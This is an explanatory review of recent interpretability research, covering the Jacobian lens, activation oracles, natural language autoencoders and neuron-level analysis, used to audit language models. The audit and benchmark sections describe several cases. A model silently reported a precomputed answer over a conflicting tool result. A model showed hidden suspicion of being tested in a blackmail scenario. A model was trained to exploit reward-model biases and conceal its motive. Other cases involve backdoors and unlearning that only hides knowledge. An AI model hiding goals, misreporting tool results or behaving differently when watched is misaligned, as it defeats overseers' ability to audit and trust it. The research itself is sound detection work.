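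In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the copied sentence, the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and name it. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction in the activations made the model answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

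They then took separately measured directions for the same concepts and split each into a part made from at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength. The lens therefore finds directions that the model uses when it reports a concept, but leaves out most of the activation vector. Its readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in one token.

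Outside tests gave mixed results. Nanda's commentary, one of those by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers tested. However, this test fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 sequences instead of 1,000, and GPT-2 is a small, old model.

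Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that part of the noise arises because the original lens averages all tokens' derivatives with equal weight, even though some are very noisy. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious tokens and adopts a change to the derivative calculation from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J directly. It showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Researchers have since applied the Jacobian lens to single neurons.

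### Models that answer questions about activations

A list of words does not show how the concepts relate. For example, "nine" and "seven" make sense only to a reader who already knows the sum. Researchers can instead try to train a language model to take the activation vector as input and describe it in sentences.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in December 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction sets some property in advance, such as a user's request for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The researchers record activations from the conversation and pair them with a question and its correct answer. In this example, the question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer mentions such paradoxes. A year later, Karvonen and colleagues added other training tasks,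 such as predicting the text around an activation, and called the resulting models Activation Oracles. These models could recover secrets that researchers had trained into a model but that appeared nowhere in the conversation.

The oracle can answer correctly without using the activations, because it is itself a language model and can guess. Denamganaï (2026) reports in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that Li and colleagues could solve the existing benchmarks from the conversation text alone. Li and colleagues also found that the answers of such models often reflect their own knowledge rather than that of the model under study.

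In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles with a simple recipe. Rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10%. One oracle was asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks and confidently gave a made-up story about memorable brand names. The wording of a question also hints at the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains.

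### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it compresses the activation vector into English text instead of a list of latents. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

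The verbalizer is a copy of the language model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's usual starting vector with the activation vector h, and the verbalizer writes a text z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the squared error, with h scaled to length 1:

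L = average of |h − ĥ|²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation vector:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

If always guessing h̄ gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Unmodified copies of the model are a poor starting point, because the verbalizer writes nonsense when it first receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The explanations therefore start out as another model's guesses about what an activation contains.

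The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass from the reconstructor back through a choice of words:

1. Sample several explanations of the same activation vector.
2. Give each one the reward −|h − ĥ|².
3. Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.
4. Train the reconstructor on the same explanations by ordinary regression.

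If four explanations give errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the last. The reward does not measure whether the text is true or even readable.

For three Claude models, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. The explanations also became more useful for recovering known facts about the input, though some gains were small. On one classification test with Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

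The two networks could develop a private code. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. In the final versions, paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The method takes a lot of compute. Training on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

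### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLAs' explanations mentioned that language well before the model began writing in it, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

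In another case, the model had to use a code tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this account.

The researchers also tested an explanation by editing it. When given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 usually rhymed it with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's next line ended in "mouse" or "house".

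Auditors most want to know about states that nobody can check directly, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but one explanation of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In other tests, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found signs of such suspicion in the explanations for 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never voiced it, and for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations was under 1%.

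These percentages are useful mainly for comparing conditions. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test, so a false alarm on one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The percentages changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

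In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that these checks do not establish that the model holds a belief, because a state that only registers that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same changes. Their objection is sound, though even such a state would be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a test resembles real use.

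### The hidden-motive benchmark

The auditing benchmark reused a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal, so the correct answer was known. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. In the benchmark, an AI agent had to discover the motive behind all these behaviors.

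Earlier agents had relied on access to the training data. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without that access, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but its two networks started as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained the relevant knowledge.

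The success rate was still low and depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, simple searches worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA helped more when agents had little other evidence, but false explanations are also hardest to catch in those cases.

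### Identifying an activation without describing it

The explanations contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the name of a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading explanations for their themes and confirming any conclusion by another method.

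Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it and still describe its role wrongly. They imagine an explanation that says a state fires on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the second part could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" does test a claim about the model's plan, but the evidence comes from what the model writes afterwards, not from the reconstruction score.

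Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying and describing in October 2026, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test needed a judge that could compare two accounts of an activation, and it used the reconstructor for this:

score(c) = cosine similarity between the reconstruction from account c and the real activation vector h

This favours the NLA, since a human reader would not have h to compare with. For each of 40 conversations, the original explanation was compared with eight explanations of activations from other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with near-copies, against 50% for guessing. Another language model had made these near-copies by changing one, two or four claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright", while keeping the text fluent. With a single changed claim, the original won 60% of comparisons (95% confidence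 interval 47% to 73%).

The angle between the real vector and its reconstruction explains the gap. With the original explanation, this angle is already about 22 degrees. Making one claim false increased it by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The score was therefore more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim.

The test covered one small model and only claims that a reader can check against the conversation, not claims about plans or intentions. It also assumed that the original explanations were true, which is doubtful for this NLA. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or did not support 93% of the NLA's claims. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would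 push the result towards 50%.

Other experiments support the same conclusion without relying on that assumption. Denamganaï describes one by Zhang and Turner, who trained an NLA from deliberately implausible summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained from ordinary summaries. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. Two NLAs can therefore have almost the same FVE while producing very different explanations.

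*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking the content words made it much worse, so it seemed to depend more on the gist of a passage than on its particular facts.

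### Changing the reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more informative, so the verbalizer was learning to convey useful information partly through false details.

They also identified information that the standard reward doesn't capture. Suppose an activation vector has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor must output a single vector, and any vector of length 1 has an average squared error of 2 over right and left. The average error is also 2 without the explanation, so a true and informative explanation doesn't increase the reward.

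Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation vector and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the explanation:

noisy vector = a × h + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

If the noisy vector lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor can recover the original. The verbalizer's reward depends on the reconstructor's accuracy at predicting the noise, summed over many noise levels.

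| Model | False or unsupported claims, standard NLA | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced false claims with little change in classification accuracy, but most claims still lacked support. The measure may be somewhat too strict because it checks claims only against the source text, which might not contain evidence for a correct statement about what the model plans to write next. The new reward still favours any text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text is true.

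### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto changed the model under study instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during the model's training, which must predict chosen content from its activations:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the second goal matters. In a small artificial setting where every fact was known, standard NLAs developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that only their own reconstructor could use. After RECAP, newly trained NLAs stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared.

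The method carried over only partly to Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. For 64 chosen words, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. A new verbalizer was less dependable, stating the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. When Dingeto edited explanations to be false but still score well, a probe detected the falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. As with concept bottlenecks, the method protects only content that someone thought to list, and it requires control over the model's training.

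### More layers, and the limits of longer training

A standard NLA receives one activation vector from one layer, though the information an auditor wants may be in other layers or earlier tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) fed the verbalizer with activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B and a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. The reconstructor still had to recover only the vector from layer 24. With input from many layers, the NLA more often revealed secret words that researchers had trained some models to hide. The average over earlier tokens helped the NLA estimate when a book was written.

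They also used a language model to check claims against the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made the explanations substantially more accurate when applied for only the last 50 training steps, but vague when applied throughout.

Their tests were closer to an auditor's work than reconstruction is. One measured whether explanations revealed an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age or a book's historical period. Qwen3-8B usually answered these questions better from the explanations than from the text, so the NLA extracted information that the model held but reported poorly when asked. Another test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

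Every score improved greatly in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, the NLA kept getting better at revealing secret words and describing concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. But it got worse at identifying a book's period and naming the technique behind an answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces useful information with details that improve reconstruction more. An auditor who chose the version with the highest FVE could therefore get a worse tool for some tasks.

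The scores for a blogger's age and misleading hints barely changed after the first 100 steps, perhaps because the activations contain little more of that information. Judging the effect of a hint means predicting what the model would have done without it. Bazzani and Mossing point to a related study by Karvonen and colleagues, which tested whether NLAs and other activation-based methods help predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None predicted this better than reading the transcript alone.

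## 2025 to 2026: the return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and natural language autoencoders all explain a model using a second network, whose errors become part of the explanation. Researchers accepted these errors because they believed that a language model's own neurons each mixed too many unrelated concepts to study directly. From late 2025, several groups retested that belief.

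Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers, all at the AI research lab Transluce, measured this preference as m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They built each circuit as follows:

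1. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to m at each token, using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Keep the k neurons with the highest estimates. A neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice.
3. On 40 new pairs, set all the other neurons to their average activations and measure m again.
4. Do the reverse, setting only the k chosen neurons to their averages.

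Step 3 gives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) ÷ (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with no neurons and 3.8 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. The same formula applied to step 4 should give a value near 0 if the circuit is complete, because the neurons outside it can't do the task on their own.

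About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, matching the best circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. Neurons had looked far worse in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices of method.

### Where to measure, and how to assign credit

In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream h:

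aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h)

MLP(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and its factor in the product acts as a gate that is open or nearly closed. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector wᵢ to the residual stream. These vectors form the down-projection matrix, so called because it turns a long list of activations into a shorter vector.

Earlier studies measured "neurons" after the down-projection, so they counted entries of MLP(h). Suppose only one neuron is active, with aᵢ = 2 and wᵢ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The output is (1, −1, 1, 1), so one active neuron looks like four active units, and in a real model it would look like thousands. When Arora and colleagues measured before the down-projection, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

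The rest of the gap came from how researchers estimate each neuron's contribution. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averages the gradient of m along the way. Each step requires a separate pass through the network, and the result can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats the model as linear around one input and requires a single pass.

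SiLU, for example, multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. For x = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 2.18, more than the output. RelP holds σ fixed at 0.88, so it gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which matches the output. Integrated gradients would also give 1.76, but only by averaging the slope over many steps. RelP also freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling steps, and it splits the credit equally when the model multiplies two quantities. Arora and colleagues used these simplifications only to choose neurons, and ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

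They found further support in two Gemma 2 models. They also traced how a model answers a two-step question, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. Anthropic had found a similar chain of steps using transcoders, which had to be trained first.

These circuits contain none of the error terms that come with a learned dictionary. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with a known answer, and finding that 200 neurons are enough for it does not show what those neurons represent.

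### The car circuit, read again

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued in an essay that most neurons are readable too, presenting this as a working hypothesis. The essay drew attention partly because Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view by co-authoring *Zoom In* and starting OpenAI's project to describe neurons with GPT-4.

The essay begins with the original example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car detector feeds into several dog neurons. Cammarata attributes the circuit to ordinary generalisation and composition, because no later neuron recovers "car" from that combination. It is the only circuit of its kind Cammarata has seen, and Cammarata knows of no others published since. This removes the best-known natural example of superposition in neurons, but toy networks still show that superposition can occur under the right conditions.

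InceptionV1 had also seemed tangled because almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

Another experiment varied network size over a 300-fold range. According to the essay, the neurons in small networks stayed readable but covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many specific cars. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, the neurons in the smallest networks should have mixed unrelated features the most.

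This is the most interesting evidence in the essay because the two accounts predict different results. But it rests on one person's reading of the neurons, and an earlier experiment suggests the opposite. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had crowd workers predict which photographs would activate a unit, the workers did no better on newer image models than on the original InceptionV1. The newer models differed from InceptionV1 in many ways besides the improvements Cammarata made, so both results can be right. A blind test of the retrained networks, using people with no stake in the answer, would help settle the question.

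### How one neuron grows several meanings

Many neurons still respond to more than one thing. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to a process the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing extends during training to something nearby, then to something near that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 design, followed its least readable neurons, and found that even there they were spreading to nearby features.

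Under superposition, a neuron's meanings have little to do with each other, and another training run could have combined them differently. Recursive generalisation makes the combination informative, because each meaning led to the next. But people can connect almost any two ideas if they are allowed several steps, so a path invented afterwards may be wrong. Watching the neuron develop during training is a better check because it shows whether the intermediate steps happened.

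A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add its vector or subtract it. Cammarata treats these two signs, or poles, as separate units. The essay reports rough counts from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Results were similar in models with trillions of weights.

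Three years earlier, Bricken and colleagues had given the median neuron of a small one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14. The two studies used different models, tools and scoring, so the difference in their scores does not measure how much neurons themselves have improved.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the same idiom in two languages could reasonably be counted as having one job or two. Weak activations make the question harder. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%.

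The tools can also make a neuron seem to have more unrelated functions than it does. An automated audit listed several for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

In the earlier SoLU models, some neurons had strong activations that matched a single feature and weak activations that mixed several others. An estimate based on strong activations is therefore of little use unless the weak ones contribute little to what the model does. Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tested whether this was the case.

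Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token at every layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

The 2.9% rise in loss is small for so large a cut, but a small change in loss can represent a large change in training compute, as OpenAI found when it converted its dictionary's error into compute. If each doubling of compute lowers a model's loss by about 3%, the rise is like losing nearly half of the compute. The weak activations matter much less than the strong ones, but together they still affect the model's predictions.

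### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also sought to understand neurons through their connections, rather than by looking for a common theme in the texts that activate them. They traced which earlier components drive each activation and which later ones use it, then grouped activations with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron that is mainly about Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

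The Colorado neuron is polysemantic by the older definition, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They count such a neuron as understood if it has few modes and each has a short description. Part of the disagreement over whether neurons are "clean" comes from this change of definition.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one of the researchers' tests, a judge model used a description to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is much better than the descriptions from 2023 did, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so 98% of its flags would be wrong. Random passages also seldom contain the near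 misses that expose a wrong description. Huang and colleagues found the same fault in the earlier scores.

The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had guessed token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the replacement could undo at most 8, the guessed values would undo about 5.8. The descriptions therefore capture much of how strongly a neuron fires as well as when it fires, at least for strong activations.

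Using the agents' descriptions, a model also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence about what activates a neuron most, though work on synthetic images had already shown that the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron can fire on many kinds of input, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector wᵢ to the residual stream. To read what neurons contribute, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic therefore used the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction into the words it makes more likely.

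In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron adds "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automatic description of when it fires did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap examined three reasons that researchers had given for abandoning neurons. To test whether neurons mix unrelated concepts, they sampled cases and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of them. To test whether a direction means one thing early in the model and something else later, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

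The remaining objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they do, and usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow the several paths the model uses at once to recall it.

The 1% figure depends on the lens. The basic Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in one token and gives noisy readings in early layers, so it could miss a neuron's second concept. The John neuron also shows that a neuron can be simpler to describe by its effect on the output than by what activates it. The word "John" fully describes its effect, but predicting when it will fire requires a list of the different Johns that activate it.

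### Neurons as detectors and controls

If neurons are readable, they should be useful without training extra tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They, or an AI agent working for them, chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated each one most, its automatic description and the words it promotes.

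The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Probes on sparse autoencoder latents had also done worse than ordinary probes. Unlike these probes, a neuron is already part of the model and needs no labels. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Sparse autoencoders had done worse than such methods on AxBench, but the two studies used different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable.

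Neurons also have an advantage in auditing. A finetuned model, meaning one given further training, keeps the same neurons as the original, so an auditor can compare the two neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that other researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had a backdoor, a trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Finetuning had reused functions that the neurons in these models already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

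They applied the same comparison to "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden. A developer who looked only at the model's lower score on a test of hazardous knowledge would have believed the knowledge was gone.

### More neurons for each token

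Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It reversed the test, fixing the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

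| Family | Size range | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The replication also found that the result for Goodfire's own model depends on which neurons are counted. Goodfire had left the model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the original 7.8%. If the neurons to keep are selected from a single pool of all active neurons, it needs 12%.

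A neuron in an expert sees only the tokens that the router sends there, so it may look selective because the router has already sorted them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from an ordinary clustering algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not test Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

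Some of the increase with size may come from the 2.9% limit. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount and the test is stricter. Even so, nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand a single token. The 200 neurons in the agreement circuit were enough because they had to preserve only a preference between two forms of a verb, while the replication required the model to keep almost all of its ability to predict text.

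The rising count is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one function, since a model could have a million perfectly clear neurons and use a quarter of them on every token. But it means that clear neurons alone would not make a large model easy to understand. The 90% figure needs a separate test, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

### Where superposition may remain

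If neurons are mostly clean, superposition may occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained transformer that uses most of its capacity compresses features in the residual stream, not in its MLP neurons.

The sizes of the two make this plausible. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and all of them read from and write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The neurons therefore carry much more information than the stream has dimensions for, so the pressure to compress is greatest in the stream.

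Linsefors also argues that superposition throughout a network would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take up more capacity than superposition saves. But the absolute-value networks of 2022 used neurons for such corrections when features were sparse enough, so whether the argument holds for a real model depends on how sparse its features are.

The last of the four arguments is that VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting a model's weights into parts, found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more. But the count could be too low if VPD missed rare parts or merged similar ones.

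Even if Linsefors is right, some neurons may have several meanings for other reasons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists features that are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons, nonlinear representations of features, and compositional codes with no separate features.

Superposition in the residual stream also makes neurons harder to study, because it produces interference between unrelated ones. As with transcoder latents, the direct connection between two neurons is a dot product. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016, and a neuron in a late layer can connect to hundreds of thousands of earlier neurons.

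Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such connections in a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They still describe neurons as polysemantic, as most researchers did that August, but note that the problem would remain even with perfect features. In their earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features had no effect over millions of tokens because the two features never fired together. To distinguish interference from useful connections, they score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it improves the model's predictions.

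Arora and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by tracing circuits on particular inputs, where most connections are inactive. But such a circuit explains only those inputs. Explaining a model's behavior on all inputs from its weights would require distinguishing real connections from accidental ones.

### Ordinary text and unusual behaviour

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) welcomed Goodfire's results but asked which texts they came from. People want interpretability mainly because models can do unexpected and harmful things in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron on ordinary documents may fail on a jailbreak, on gibberish, on tokens that make some models behave strangely, or on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. The essay also suggests paying special attention to texts that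 developers emphasise in later training, such as system prompts and the documents that set out a model's intended character.

The proposed standard is whether an explanation tells a person more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. Natural language autoencoders had failed a similar comparison. Most of the published neuron studies predict when a neuron fires or how altering it changes the output, which doesn't test this standard. The successes in explaining a whole behaviour involve short, well-defined tasks such as verb agreement, or hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. Nobody has yet explained an AI agent's long plan neuron by neuron, which is much harder because hundreds of thousands of neurons take part at each of many thousands of tokens.

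### Anthropic changes its priorities

Ten days after Anthropic published the two neuron studies, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that full decomposition was no longer the main focus of the company's interpretability team. For years the team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

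One reason is that developers can rely less on a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the thinking happens only in the activations, monitors will have to inspect them.

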